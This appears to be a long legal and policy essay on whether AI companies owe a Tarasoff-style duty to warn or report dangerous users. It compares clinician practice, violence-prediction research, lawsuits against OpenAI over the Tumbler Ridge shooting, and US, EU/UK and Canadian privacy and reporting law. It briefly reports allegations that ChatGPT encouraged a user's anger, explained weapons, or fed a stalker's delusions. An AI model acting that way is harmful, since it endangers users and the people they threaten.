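English law has a similar permission. In *W v Egdell* (1990), lawyers for a man detained after killing five people hired a psychiatrist, hoping his report would help get the man released. The psychiatrist concluded that the man was still dangerous, and the lawyers withdrew the application. Worried that nobody responsible for the man would see the report, the psychiatrist sent it to the hospital, and a copy went to the Home Office. The Court of Appeal held that the risk to the public justified breaking confidence.

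Canada's leading case, *Smith v Jones* (1999), concerned a defendant who told a psychiatrist hired by his own lawyer that he planned to kidnap, rape and kill prostitutes in part of Vancouver. The Supreme Court of Canada allowed disclosure, even though lawyer-client privilege is among the law's strongest protections. It looked for a clear risk to an identifiable person or group, a danger of death or serious injury, and imminence. The court defined imminence more broadly than the everyday word, requiring a threat to create a sense of urgency but allowing the violence to be some way off. That definition fits the case of someone who plans an attack for months better than OpenAI's 2025 threshold did.

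The following table applies these rules to the original messages in case C as if a patient had said them to a clinician.

| Rule | Main condition | Result in case C |
|---|---|---|
| California's statute | A serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim | No duty, because he hasn't made a threat |
| *Volk* in Washington | A foreseeable victim | The clinician must assess the danger and may have to act |
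| HIPAA exception | A serious and imminent threat | Probably no permission yet |
| *W v Egdell* | A real risk of serious harm to the public | Probably no permission yet |
| *Smith v Jones* | An identifiable target, serious harm and urgency | The target is clear, but the rest is missing |

### What clinicians do before warning anyone

A careful clinician explains the limits of confidentiality before treatment begins. *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots* (2026), an editorial in a psychiatry journal, describes this as part of informed consent, in which patients learn that suicidal or homicidal intent may oblige the therapist to break confidence. The editorial contrasts this with commercial chatbots, where no licensed professional oversees the conversation and companies often respond only after something has gone wrong.

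If a patient says something alarming, the clinician asks about it. Many clinicians use a structured guide such as the HCR-20, which lists 20 factors, including past violence, current symptoms and the patient's likely living situation. The clinician considers how each factor applies to this patient and makes a judgement instead of adding up a score. Talking to a colleague can reveal an overreaction or something the clinician missed, and it also creates a record of why the clinician acted or didn't.

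Clinicians generally try the least intrusive step that could work. They might see the patient more often, change the medication, or ask a patient who has a gun to leave it with his brother. They try voluntary admission to hospital before involuntary admission, and if there is time, they tell the patient about a warning before giving it. Renée Binder and Dale McNiel (1996) interviewed trainee psychiatrists who had given such warnings, and most thought the treatment had suffered little. That is reassuring, but the trainees were judging their own decisions, and patients who never came back couldn't give their views.

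An AI company can take few of these middle steps, because its reviewer can't give the man in case C a Thursday appointment or ask to speak to his brother. The assistant could do some of the clinician's work, such as suggesting that someone else look after the gun.

### How well clinicians predict violence

Charles Lidz and colleagues (1993) compared patients whom clinicians in a psychiatric emergency department had judged likely to be violent with similar patients who had raised no such concern. Over six months, 53% of the first group and 36% of the second were violent. The clinicians' predictions were better than chance overall but not for female patients, and almost half of the patients they had judged likely to be violent were not.

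Structured tools have a different weakness, which is that they flag many people who do not become violent. Seena Fazel and colleagues (2012) combined studies covering nearly 25,000 people, mostly offenders and psychiatric patients. Tools designed to predict violence identified 92% of those who became violent but also classed 64% of the others as at risk. A hospital can use such a tool to decide whom to assess more closely, but a company that applied it to a billion users would flag several hundred million people.

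Predictions can be poor and a duty to act on them can still save lives, so researchers have also studied what the duty itself does. Griffin Edwards (2014) asked whether homicides changed after states adopted duty-to-warn laws. States adopted different laws at different times, which let him compare each state's change with what was happening elsewhere. In simplified form, his model is:

log(homicide rate) = state effect + year effect + *β* × mandatory duty + other factors

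The state effect accounts for lasting differences between states, such as Louisiana always having more murders than Vermont, and the year effect accounts for national rises and falls. The remaining term, *β*, is the change associated with a mandatory duty, which Edwards estimated at about 5% more homicides. Clark had predicted such an increase because patients may hide their thoughts or avoid treatment, and therapists may avoid patients who seem dangerous.

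There are good reasons to doubt the estimate. A state may tighten its law because violence is already rising, and the estimate would then wrongly attribute that rise to the law. Crack cocaine also raised homicide rates sharply in some states but not others when many of these laws were new. Economists have since shown that this kind of comparison can mislead when states change their laws at different times and the effect changes over time. Edwards also had no data on individual patients, so he couldn't see whether anyone had avoided therapy.

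The size of the effect is hard to believe too. If people who were in therapy, or would have been without the law, committed 10% of all homicides, a 5% rise in the total would require killings by that group to increase by half. This could happen, but that's a large increase to attribute to a rule many patients have never heard of. The study is a reason to take the harm silence can cause seriously, but we can't use it to estimate how many deaths a reporting duty for AI companies would cause or prevent.

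### How far the analogy holds

The Tarasoff ruling depended on the relationship between therapist and patient. A therapist agrees to care for one person, while OpenAI supplies software to more than a billion, most of whom want help with ordinary tasks. Tumbler RidgeLines' *Cia, Maya and Dalia file lawsuit against OpenAI, makers of ChatGPT* quotes one family's lawsuit, which claims that OpenAI did owe a duty to report because it knowingly let ChatGPT give the shooter "pseudo-psychological treatment". Ryan Calo, a co-director of the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab, has wondered whether a therapist's obligation would be appropriate when someone uses chat in place of a therapist, according to Tech Policy Lab's *If chatbots are therapists, what are obligations?* (2026).

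Many people do use chatbots this way, but a duty based on how the user treats the assistant would cover a man who confides his rage at a colleague and leave out one who coolly asks about ammunition and exits. The company's own decision to investigate someone is a better basis, because once a reviewer has opened a user's conversations to judge whether he is dangerous, the company is dealing with one person and knows a good deal about him.

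The "should have known" part of Tarasoff is hard to apply to chat reviewers, who have less training than therapists. A court can compare a psychiatrist with what competent psychiatrists do, but chat reviewing is not a comparable profession, and a jury that already knows about an attack would be tempted to think anyone should have seen it coming. Mosk's narrower version avoids most of this problem because it depends only on what the defendant actually concluded. If OpenAI's staff identified a credible threat and recommended telling the police, as the families allege, their lack of clinical training is a weak excuse for ignoring their recommendation.

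In some respects the company knows more than a therapist, because it may have months of the user's exact words rather than notes from a weekly hour-long session. But the company's reviewer can't see the person or ask another question before deciding, as a therapist can.

Warning someone about a danger takes very little control over the person who poses it. Poddar was an outpatient who had stopped seeing Moore, and the court didn't require therapists to have complete control over a patient. A company can't detain a user, and a banned user can open another account, but this limited control is a weaker objection to a duty to warn than it first appears. It is a stronger objection to a broader duty to stop the attack.

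Unlike Moore, the company may also have helped create the danger, for example if its assistant encouraged a user's anger or explained how to use a weapon. Lee explains in *british columbia is suing openai* that in Canadian law, someone who creates or controls a source of danger can owe a duty to warn people foreseeably at risk. A court could apply this rule without treating ChatGPT as a therapist, though no Canadian court has yet applied it to a technology company in this way.

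Lior considers it a serious difficulty that many violent conversations have no clear target, whereas Tarasoff was identified by name. This slightly overstates the contrast. In the court's account, Poddar hadn't named her, but Moore could readily have worked out who she was. A company could often identify someone from a job title or a street. That is much harder when a user talks about "a school" or "people", and under *Thompson* a threat that vague might create no duty at all. In case C, the colleague is easy to identify, but there is no threat.

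The strongest objection to extending this duty to AI assistants is the number of users. A therapist with 40 patients may have to make this decision a few times in a career, and can spend an afternoon on it. In the earlier example of a service with a billion users, reviewers still escalated about 14 harmless people for each one planning an attack. A therapist can meet the duty by thinking carefully, but a service that large would need a very accurate screening system, which nobody has shown to be possible.

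Confidentiality could count for or against requiring AI companies to warn. Therapists who warn a victim break a promise that their profession and the law require them to keep. AI companies in the United States have much weaker duties of confidentiality, so Lior argues that requiring them to warn would be easier to justify. But Clark's argument was about whether patients would speak freely, which depends on how confidential they believe the conversation is. Users who assume that their chats are protected like therapy could feel just as betrayed as a patient, without having heard the explanation of confidentiality's limits that a patient gets at the first appointment. Sam Altman has said he would like the law to protect the confidentiality of AI conversations. If legislators agree, they will have to decide whether to include an exception for threats, as they did for therapists.

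The analogy therefore supports a duty to act on a serious danger that staff have already recognised, but it gives little support to a duty to find every dangerous user.

The Tarasoff case also raises the question of warning the person in danger, which AI companies rarely discuss. Moore had told the police, but nobody warned Tatiana Tarasoff before she was killed. If the man in case C writes that he will kill his colleague on Friday, a report to the police may protect the colleague only if the police contact him. The company shouldn't normally phone the colleague itself, because he couldn't tell a real warning from a prank, and its staff couldn't protect him afterwards. It should give the police the colleague's name and ask them to consider warning him.

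### Lior's narrow duty and the problem of not looking

Anat Lior, who teaches law at Drexel University, has made the most developed case for giving AI companies a limited version of the therapist's duty. In a May article, she proposes that the duty should arise only when a system has flagged a user's behaviour and people have reviewed it, and that it could at first cover only the most serious and credible threats. The company would then have to take reasonable steps, which might include restricting the account or telling the authorities or an emergency contact.

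Extending the duty to AI companies is attractive partly because courts could use ordinary negligence law. They could ask what the company knew and whether it responded reasonably, without first deciding whether a chatbot is a product or whether its design was defective. The duty would also build on systems that companies already run. And if companies knew when they had to act, they would have less reason to set their own thresholds in private.

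The obvious objection is that the duty would reward companies that review nothing, because they would never trigger it, while a careful competitor could be sued over every decision its staff got wrong. Lior recognises this danger but expects courts to reject wilful blindness as a defence, since companies already have clear evidence that serious harm can occur.

That answer covers a company that switches off its monitoring after a string of killings, but it is less convincing for small changes whose motive the company can deny. A company could raise the score a conversation needs before a person reviews it, and plausibly say it wanted fewer false positives. It could also let software close accounts. OpenAI already plans automatic pauses for users who repeatedly fixate on violence. If the duty to warn arises only after a human review, a company could ban a dangerous user without ever coming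 under that duty.

Lior's main example shows the same gap. Google's systems allegedly flagged Jonathan Gavalas's account 38 times, and in April Lior suggested that that many flags might be enough to support a duty to protect him. But under the condition in her May article, they wouldn't be enough unless a person had also read the conversations.

A better trigger would be either a human finding of serious danger or an enforcement action for threatened violence, including an automatic ban. The company would then have to review every such ban promptly and decide whether to tell someone. This would remove the easiest way to avoid the duty without requiring the company to read everybody's conversations. The company could still flag fewer people, so regulators would need to test its classifiers against known examples.

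Companies also have reasons besides this duty to keep looking. They want to stop fraud and abuse, and ignoring violent users risks other lawsuits and a great deal of bad publicity. But these incentives already existed in June 2025.

A duty to warn also needs to protect companies that make honest mistakes, or they will report whenever they have any doubt. California therapists can meet their duty by making reasonable efforts to notify the victim and the police. An equivalent rule could protect a company that decided not to report, if it followed a published standard and recorded its reasons.

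### The suits against OpenAI

On 21 September 2026 British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI and Altman in federal court in California. Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, counts it as the 38th suit in that court over the shooting, after seven by families in April and 30 more on 2 September. The province wants to recover public costs, including policing, trauma care and replacing the school, but hasn't named a sum.

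The province's first claim relies on *Tarasoff*. Like the families, the province alleges that OpenAI's leaders overruled reviewers who wanted to tell the police. According to Michigan Public (2026), one of the April complaints also alleges that the automated system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning". If the plaintiffs can prove this, they won't need to persuade a jury that OpenAI should have noticed something it missed.

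*Thompson* would still be an obstacle for plaintiffs, because the public accounts of the June 2025 conversations don't mention a named victim. California's statute might not protect OpenAI directly, since it limits the liability of psychotherapists. But a court that extended *Tarasoff* to an AI company without the later limits would hold the company to a stricter rule than a psychiatrist, which would be hard to defend.

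Two of the province's other claims avoid some of these difficulties. One is that OpenAI negligently supplied ChatGPT again to someone it had already banned for violent misuse. The other is that OpenAI publicly undertook to detect and refer threats, then did so carelessly. Sharma notes that the second claim may depend on whether police or the public relied on OpenAI's promises. Liability on that basis could also lead companies to promise less.

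Causation may be as hard to prove as duty. In *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, Ayanian expects negligence claims in related suits over suicide and murder to depend on it. In California, the plaintiffs must show that OpenAI's conduct was a substantial factor in the deaths. For the failure to report, they must persuade a jury that Canadian police would probably have acted on a report in June 2025 and so prevented the attack the following February. *Tarasoff* is an uncomfortable precedent on this point because the police in that case did get a report and let Poddar go.

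OpenAI's first defence is that the cases are in the wrong court. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, reports that the company filed dozens of motions to dismiss. Its lawyers say any legal action should take place in British Columbia, according to Proctor (2026), in *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*. An ordinary argument for this is that the victims, the police and the school are all there. But the choice of court also affects the money at stake, since British Columbia's law, as Lee points out, sharply limits what a family can recover for the death of a child.

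OpenAI has addressed the duty more directly in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It has also raised a free-speech defence, which a victim's widow disputes, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The argument that it could not have known is much weaker in the Tumbler Ridge cases, where OpenAI staff had reviewed the account. Critics of Lior's proposal worry about this difference.

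A suit by a woman using the name Jane Doe may fit the duty to protect better than any of the shooting cases. She alleges that ChatGPT fed the delusions of a man who was stalking her. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes her claim that she reported him to OpenAI, which called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but didn't restrict his account. Police later arrested him, and prosecutors charged him with four felonies. Her April request for an emergency order, *Doe OpenAI Ex Parte Application for TRO 4.10.2026* (2026), states that a court had found him mentally incompetent and committed him to a psychiatric facility, then ordered his release because the state had delayed his transfer.

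Here the victim was known and had supplied the information herself, much as the father did in *Ewing*. She already knew about the danger, so a warning would have been useless. She wanted OpenAI to stop making the danger worse, which a duty to protect could cover but a duty to warn could not.

Other suits use "failure to warn" in a different sense. Bond reports that Florida sued OpenAI in June for failing to tell users that ChatGPT could be dangerous. That claim concerns the safety information that comes with a product, and a state could win it without establishing any duty to report a user to the police. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a case against OpenAI over two deaths. The issue was whether related state cases would resolve all the claims, so this early ruling doesn't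 establish a duty to report either.

British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blames OpenAI for the September lawsuits, saying it walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026)). As of 5 December 2026, no court is known to have decided whether OpenAI had a duty to tell the police about the shooter.

But the plaintiffs have won an important ruling on evidence. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request to keep all the shooter's chat logs sealed and ordered their release on 8 December, except for conversations about making weapons and explosives. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) quotes her calling ChatGPT's replies to a self-identified minor with mental health problems "a central issue in these cases". The logs may let outsiders judge how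 alarming the June 2025 conversations were. The families will need OpenAI's internal records or staff testimony to prove what the reviewers recommended and who overruled them.

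## What the law permits, forbids and requires

While courts in California consider whether OpenAI should have told the police about the Tumbler Ridge shooter, other laws already govern what a company may do with what a user discloses in a crisis. In the United States, Europe and Canada, a company can usually go to the police if it believes a user is about to kill someone. Their laws differ more on suicide, what the company must tell the user afterwards, and the rights of people like the colleague in case C.

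### United States

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 is the main federal law on private messages that a company holds for its users. Congress wrote it with email and data-processing services in mind. A covered provider must not disclose the contents of a user's messages unless an exception applies. One exception, section 2702(b)(8), lets a provider give messages to a government body if the provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury to any person requires disclosure without delay. Section 2702(c)(4) does the same for account records, such as a name or billing address.

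"Any person" includes the user, so in case B the company could pass the man's messages to a 911 centre, which a local government normally runs. The exception doesn't cover disclosure to a private crisis line or his sister, so the company would need another exception to tell them what he wrote. The most obvious is his consent, which OpenAI obtains in advance through Trusted Contact.

Anthropic took four days to tell the police about the threat to its chief executive, so it would struggle to argue that an emergency required disclosure "without delay". Cheon and colleagues note that the Act also lets providers disclose information to protect their own rights or property, and Anthropic may have relied on that instead. Another exception covers messages that a provider obtained inadvertently and that appear to concern a crime, but a company that scans for threats can hardly say it found one inadvertently.

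It isn't settled whether the Act covers chatbots, and Cheon and colleagues leave the question open. The Act applies to services that let people send or receive electronic communications, and to services that store or process data for the public. A chatbot processes what users type, but the Act protects data held by a processing service only if the provider isn't authorised to access it for other purposes, and many AI companies train on chats. In 2024 a California appeal court used similar reasoning to hold that the Act did not cover Snap and Meta, and the state's supreme court agreed to review the ruling.

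If the Act applies, the company in case C can report the user only in an emergency or under another exception. If it doesn't, federal law leaves the decision largely to the company's privacy policy. Anthropic's policy allows disclosure to prevent serious harm to property as well as people. Users would therefore be better protected if courts ruled that chatbots are legally similar to email. Christakis, a law professor cited by Cheon and colleagues, objects that even the emergency rules suit email better than a system in which companies make these decisions privately and at scale.

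Section 2703 governs compelled disclosure and, like OpenAI's policy, requires a warrant for messages and a subpoena for account details. If the Act doesn't cover chatbots, the Constitution may still require a warrant. The Supreme Court has long held that people lose much of their protection for information they voluntarily give to a company, but in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) it refused to extend that rule to detailed phone location records. Months of private conversation are at least as revealing, so courts have good reason to give them the same protection.

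The Act doesn't require a company to tell the user about an emergency disclosure or a warrant, and a judge can forbid the company from telling them. Cheon and colleagues read 27 public documents from six American AI companies, and none of the companies said whether it would notify a user it had reported to the police on its own initiative.

HIPAA seldom applies, because it covers health providers, insurers and the firms that work for them. The man in case B told a consumer app about his pills, so HIPAA doesn't bind the company as it would his doctor. Some states have tried to fill this gap. Washington's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, covers information about a person's physical or mental health even when no clinician is involved. A company needs consent to collect or share it beyond what the service requires, and users can have it deleted. The Act makes an exception for reporting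 illegal activity, which fits case C better than case B because attempting suicide isn't a crime.

### The duty to report child abuse material

American companies do have to report one kind of content, apparent child sexual abuse material, without waiting for police to ask. Section 2258A of the same federal code requires a provider that learns of such material to report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which alerts the police. The duty applies whether or not anyone is in immediate danger, but it doesn't require the provider to search for the material.

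The reporting system under this law already has trouble with images, which reviewers can confirm far more easily than threats. Cheon and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Grossman and others that documented poor-quality reports and overloaded police. A similar duty to report every possible threat would make both problems worse.

### California's crisis protocols

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, mainly regulates how the assistant replies. It applies to "companion chatbots", defined as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over multiple interactions. This definition may cover general-purpose assistants, but the law excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity.

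An operator must have a protocol to stop the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must publish details of it online. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the chatbot must refer them to a crisis line or similar service. From July 2027, operators must also tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention every year how many crisis referrals they made and how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts, without including personal information about users. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

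Under this law, the man in case B should get a crisis number, but no one has to contact him or anyone else. The annual count will be useful mainly for comparing companies, because a high number could mean either good detection or too many false positives. The law doesn't require referrals to the police, and its crisis protocol doesn't cover threats to others, so it adds no duties in case C. New York's 2025 law on AI companions also requires operators to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services, but doesn't require a police report either.

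### European Union and United Kingdom

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a legal basis for everything it does with personal data, including storing it and scanning it for signs of danger. The UK kept most of these rules after leaving the EU. American law mostly governs whether a company may disclose a message, whereas the GDPR also requires the company to justify keeping it.

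Article 6 of the GDPR provides six legal bases for processing personal data. One covers processing that is necessary to protect someone's vital interests, which broadly means their life. Health information needs a second justification under Article 9, where the vital interests rule applies only if the person the data concerns is physically or legally incapable of giving consent.

This creates a serious problem in case B. While the man is awake and typing, the company can ask whether he wants an ambulance, so it can't easily claim that he is incapable of consenting. If he stops replying after an overdose, it has a much stronger claim. But if he has taken the pills, is still writing and refuses help, the company would have to argue that the overdose or his mental state had taken away his capacity, or find another condition in national law. UK law has a safeguarding condition, but the adults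 it covers are those who can't protect themselves because of their needs for care and support, and he may not be one of them.

Calling the ambulance is still the right decision, and a regulator seems very unlikely to punish a company for saving his life. But companies shouldn't have to rely on a regulator's sympathy, so legislators could add a narrow condition for life-threatening emergencies in which someone refuses help, and require the company to explain its decision to that person afterwards.

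The same article makes it difficult to scan everyone's messages for suicidal thoughts, because a flag that marks someone as suicidal is itself health data. The rule about incapacity can't justify flagging millions of people who are able to consent. A company could ask for explicit consent when someone opens an account, or look for a basis in national law. These restrictions may be why Facebook didn't run its suicide-detection software in the EU.

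Reporting threats against other people is easier to justify under the GDPR. A company can rely on its legitimate interests unless the user's rights outweigh them. Recital 50, part of the explanatory text at the start of the regulation, treats reporting possible crimes or threats to public security to the authorities as a legitimate interest. In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 goes further by listing crime prevention, emergencies and safeguarding as "recognised" interests, which companies needn't balance against the user's. Article 10 of the GDPR also allows private companies to process information about criminal offences only where national or EU law authorises it. In the UK, such information can include allegations. A database of users whom staff suspect of planning violence would therefore need its own legal justification, even if each report to the police was lawful.

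EU law may also require a report. Article 18 of the Digital Services Act applies to hosting services, which store information at a user's request. If such a service learns of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety, it must promptly inform the authorities. This covers past crimes and likely future ones, even if they aren't imminent. A service that saves a user's chat history arguably hosts it, but a company could answer that storage is incidental to generating replies. If the article applies, a reviewer in Europe who reads "I'm doing it on Friday" would almost certainly have to report it.

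The UK has no equivalent general duty, although withholding information that could help prevent terrorism can be a crime.

European police can also compel disclosure across borders more quickly than before. Since August 2026, authorities in one EU country have been able to send a production order directly to certain service providers in another. The provider must normally answer within ten days, or within eight hours in an emergency. The rule applies only to providers that store or process data for users as a defining part of their service, so whether it covers chatbots may be disputed too.

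### What European users can demand

The GDPR requires data minimisation. A company may have a good reason to keep the messages in case C while a reviewer assesses them, but that doesn't justify keeping every user's chats for years because one might turn out to matter. The company must also tell users in advance who may receive their data, including broad categories such as public authorities.

A user can ask for a copy of their data, which should normally include any safety summary or flag as well as the chats. The company has a month to respond, or longer if the request is complex. It can withhold some material where national law allows, for example if disclosure would damage a criminal investigation. The man in case B could use this right to find out whether the company had recorded him as suicidal and, if the record was wrong, have it corrected. He can also ask the company to erase his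 data, but it may keep what it needs to meet a legal duty or defend itself in court.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions made by software alone that have legal or similarly significant effects. An automatic police report would almost certainly qualify, and a permanent ban might. The restriction applies unless a human reviewer actually makes the decision. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score could itself be an automated decision when lenders relied heavily on it. A company whose reviewers approve nearly every high-risk score could face the same argument. The UK has since relaxed its version of the rule but kept tighter limits on decisions that use health data, which would probably still cover decisions based on a suicide flag.

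### Canada's current privacy law

Canada already requires companies that disclose someone's information in an emergency to tell that person. The federal *Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act* (PIPEDA, 2000) lets an organisation share personal information without consent with a person who needs it because of an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security. The recipient doesn't have to be a government body, so in case B the company could contact an ambulance service, a crisis line or his sister. If the person the information is about is alive, the organisation must inform them in writing without delay, according to the Act's wording as reproduced by Proteus Cyber, a software company.

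This rule fits case B well. It allows help without pretending that the man can't consent, and he learns what the company did. In case C, immediate notice could be dangerous, because a message saying "We have told the police about you" might prompt the user to act sooner. The company can avoid this by using another PIPEDA exception, which doesn't require it to notify the user. That exception lets an organisation, on its own initiative, give a government institution information that it reasonably believes relates to a crime that is about to happen.

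The same report could require notice or not, depending on which exception the company chooses. A better rule would let a company delay notice for a fixed period when there is a real danger of violence, and extend the delay only if a judge agreed.

*Bill C-36* (2026), introduced in the House of Commons of Canada in June, would replace this law but keep both exceptions and the difference between them. It would also transfer oversight of private companies from the Privacy Commissioner to a new regulator, according to Gowling WLG's *Ottawa tables long awaited federal privacy reform legislation*. In July, the bill was awaiting second-reading debate, according to the Parliament of Canada's page on *C-36* (2026). Department of Justice Canada acknowledges in a statement on the bill that some of its provisions on official access to personal information could affect the constitutional right against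 unreasonable searches.

A separate bill, C-22, would let police compel disclosure of a subscriber's identity on "reasonable grounds to suspect", a lower standard than the current one. Parliament Audit's *In a Single Day, the Lawful Access Bill Cleared Committee, Report Stage* (2026) reports that the House passed it on 18 June and sent it to the Senate. The bill would make it easier for police to identify someone who made a threat under a username, but also to identify people on a much weaker suspicion.

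### Canada's Bill C-34

Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), the proposed Safe Social Media Act, would regulate chatbots that can simulate a lasting human-like relationship, including friendship or therapeutic support. It would cover those that reach a number of users that the government has yet to set, and the government could also designate smaller ones for regulation if they pose a significant risk. The House of Commons received the bill on 10 June.

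Section 51 applies when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, or an intention to self-harm or to do something that could kill or seriously injure someone. The chatbot must "immediately interrupt its interaction with the user" and direct them to an appropriate crisis service that is available at that moment and can connect them with a human being. This goes beyond California's law because it covers threats to others and wouldn't allow a link to a helpline that is closed.

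The word "interrupt" is a problem because in case B a company might obey by ending the chat, which could leave the man alone at the worst time. The bill doesn't prohibit the assistant from continuing the chat after giving him the number, and the regulator should make that clear. In case C, the original messages probably wouldn't trigger section 51, because the user hasn't expressed an intention to hurt anyone. If he writes that he will attack his colleague on Friday, the company has to find a crisis service for someone who wants to kill, and there are far fewer of those than suicide lines.

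The bill wouldn't require a company to report him to the police. Section 17 would require a new Digital Safety Commission to issue guidelines on when a company *should* notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) about content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. The section doesn't mention imminence. Ignoring the guidelines wouldn't by itself break a chatbot operator's duty to "act responsibly", because section 17 isn't among the rules that section 48 lists for meeting that duty.

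The guidelines could also conflict with privacy law. Under both PIPEDA and Bill C-36, the exception for crimes requires reasonable grounds to *believe* that the information relates to a crime, while the guidelines would concern reasonable grounds to *suspect* a risk. Unless there was also an emergency, a company that followed the guidelines might disclose more than privacy law allowed. The Commission must take privacy into account when it writes the guidelines, but Parliament could remove the conflict by stating which standard applies.

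The bill's transparency rules are useful but incomplete. Section 55 requires a company to publish an accessible description of how it handles users in crisis. Section 58 requires it to give the Commission a digital safety plan that includes its criteria, "if any", for notifying police, how many times it did so, which agencies it told and in what circumstances. The company must also publish the plan, but without the circumstances of any report or any other details of a report that could prejudice an investigation. It can also leave out confidential technical or commercial information. A company might use that last exception to hide its threshold for notifying police, which Geist and others have asked companies to disclose. The bill should specify that the threshold isn't confidential, even if the details of the detection software are.

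Companies would have a strong financial reason to comply. BLG's *Canada moves to regulate online safety* puts the maximum administrative penalty at 10 million Canadian dollars or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater, and fines for offences could be higher.

In *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an Epoch Times article, Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian legal advocacy group, argues that such penalties will push companies to monitor more conversations and report more people to the police. He is right that a chatbot can't respond to every suicidal statement unless software checks every message. Under section 12, companies needn't search for "harmful content", but a man's statement that he has pills beside him doesn't meet the bill's definition of that term, so the section offers him little protection. Still,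 the large companies already scan conversations. The duty in section 51 is to direct the user to help, so Neilson goes too far when he describes it as a duty to refer the conversation itself, possibly to the RCMP.

The Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act* says companies won't have to do anything that unreasonably limits users' expression. The bill includes that protection in its rules on age checks and on harmful content on social media, but not in its division on chatbots, which contains the duty to interrupt. The social media rules also list factors for judging whether a company's measures are adequate. The chatbot rules don't, an omission arcanistzed criticises in *The Safe Social Media Act Has a Chatbot Problem*.

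The Department of Justice Canada's Charter Statement on *Bill C-34* (2026), tabled on 19 October, identifies the constitutional rights that the bill may affect, including freedom of expression and protection against unreasonable searches. It says that freedom of expression protects almost any attempt to convey meaning, except through violence or threats of violence. The man in case B could therefore claim that protection when he writes about suicide, but the user in case C could not if he threatened to kill his colleague.

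The right against searches limits what the state may do, so it doesn't normally apply to a company that decides for itself to call the police. But if a company reports someone under official guidelines because it fears official penalties, the defendant could argue that the company searched his conversations on the government's behalf. That argument is weaker while the guidelines are optional.

Much of the bill's effect will depend on later regulations, which could add crisis measures and forbid more kinds of chatbot behaviour. In *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026), Geist reports that one member of Parliament defended this approach by claiming that settling every issue in the text would produce a 1,500-page bill. Geist found that implausible, and in his committee testimony, *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act* (2026), he again brought up how many issues the bill leaves unresolved.

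As of 5 December 2026, the House of Commons heritage committee had one day of public testimony left and planned to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The government has a majority and can decide which amendments pass. Most of the argument has been about online hate and a ban on social media accounts for under-16s, so the chatbot sections could become law with much less scrutiny.

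### Case C under the three systems

The table compares the original messages, in which the user complains about his colleague and mentions a gun, with the later message "I'm doing it on Friday." It is based on current laws.

| Question | United States | EU and UK | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| May the company store the messages? | Yes; federal law sets no general time limit | Yes, for as long as a lawful purpose requires | Yes, for as long as a lawful purpose requires |
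| May it report the original messages? | Probably not if the Stored Communications Act applies; otherwise its own policy largely decides | Probably not | Probably not |
| May it report the Friday message? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Must it report the Friday message? | No general federal duty | EU: probably, if the service counts as hosting. UK: generally no | No general duty |
| Must it disclose the chats if police have a valid warrant or order? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
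| Must it tell the user about its own report? | No | It must explain possible recipients in advance, but may be able to withhold details of the report | Yes under the emergency exception; no under the crime exception |

Bill C-34 would change the Canadian column less than its critics fear. It would require the company to interrupt the chat after the Friday message and disclose any reporting criteria to the Commission, but the company would still decide whether to call the police.

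### People who never used the service

The colleague in case C has never accepted the company's terms of use, but the company holds some information about him. How much legal protection he has depends on where he lives.

American law gives the colleague few rights. The Stored Communications Act protects the user's messages, whoever they are about. California's consumer privacy law lets residents ask larger companies what personal information those companies hold about them, but they can demand deletion only of information the company collected *from* them. The colleague could in principle learn that the company has his name, but he couldn't make it delete what the user typed.

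Under the GDPR, a person whom a user mentions has rights including access, erasure and objection. A company that obtains someone's data from another source should normally inform that person within a month, unless this would take disproportionate effort. That exception is reasonable when users mention millions of friends, bosses and former partners every day, but it is much harder to justify once a reviewer has opened an investigation into a threat against one named man. The company could still say that telling him would seriously impair the investigation, but it should have to reconsider that reason as the case develops.

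Canada's emergency exception could incidentally protect the colleague. If the company gives police his name as the likely victim, it discloses his personal information as well as the user's. Read literally, the notice requirement then applies to him too, so he could receive the warning that nobody gave Tatiana Tarasoff. In practice, the company may have no address for him, and if it relies on the crime exception it needn't notify him at all. PIPEDA normally prevents a company from giving someone access to records that would reveal another person's information, but it makes an exception when a life is in danger. That exception helps the colleague only if he already suspects enough to ask for the records.

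These rights can also endanger people. In case A, the violent partner could ask the company for everything it holds about him. The woman's account of his violence is his personal data as well as hers, and he could learn from even a confirmation that it exists that she has been looking for help. European law lets a company refuse access that would harm the rights of others, and Canadian law generally protects her information too. The company should use those protections even if the partner proves his identity, because that doesn't make the disclosure safe. Where the law allows, it should give him the same neutral reply it would give if it had found nothing.

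## How to write the policy as testable rules

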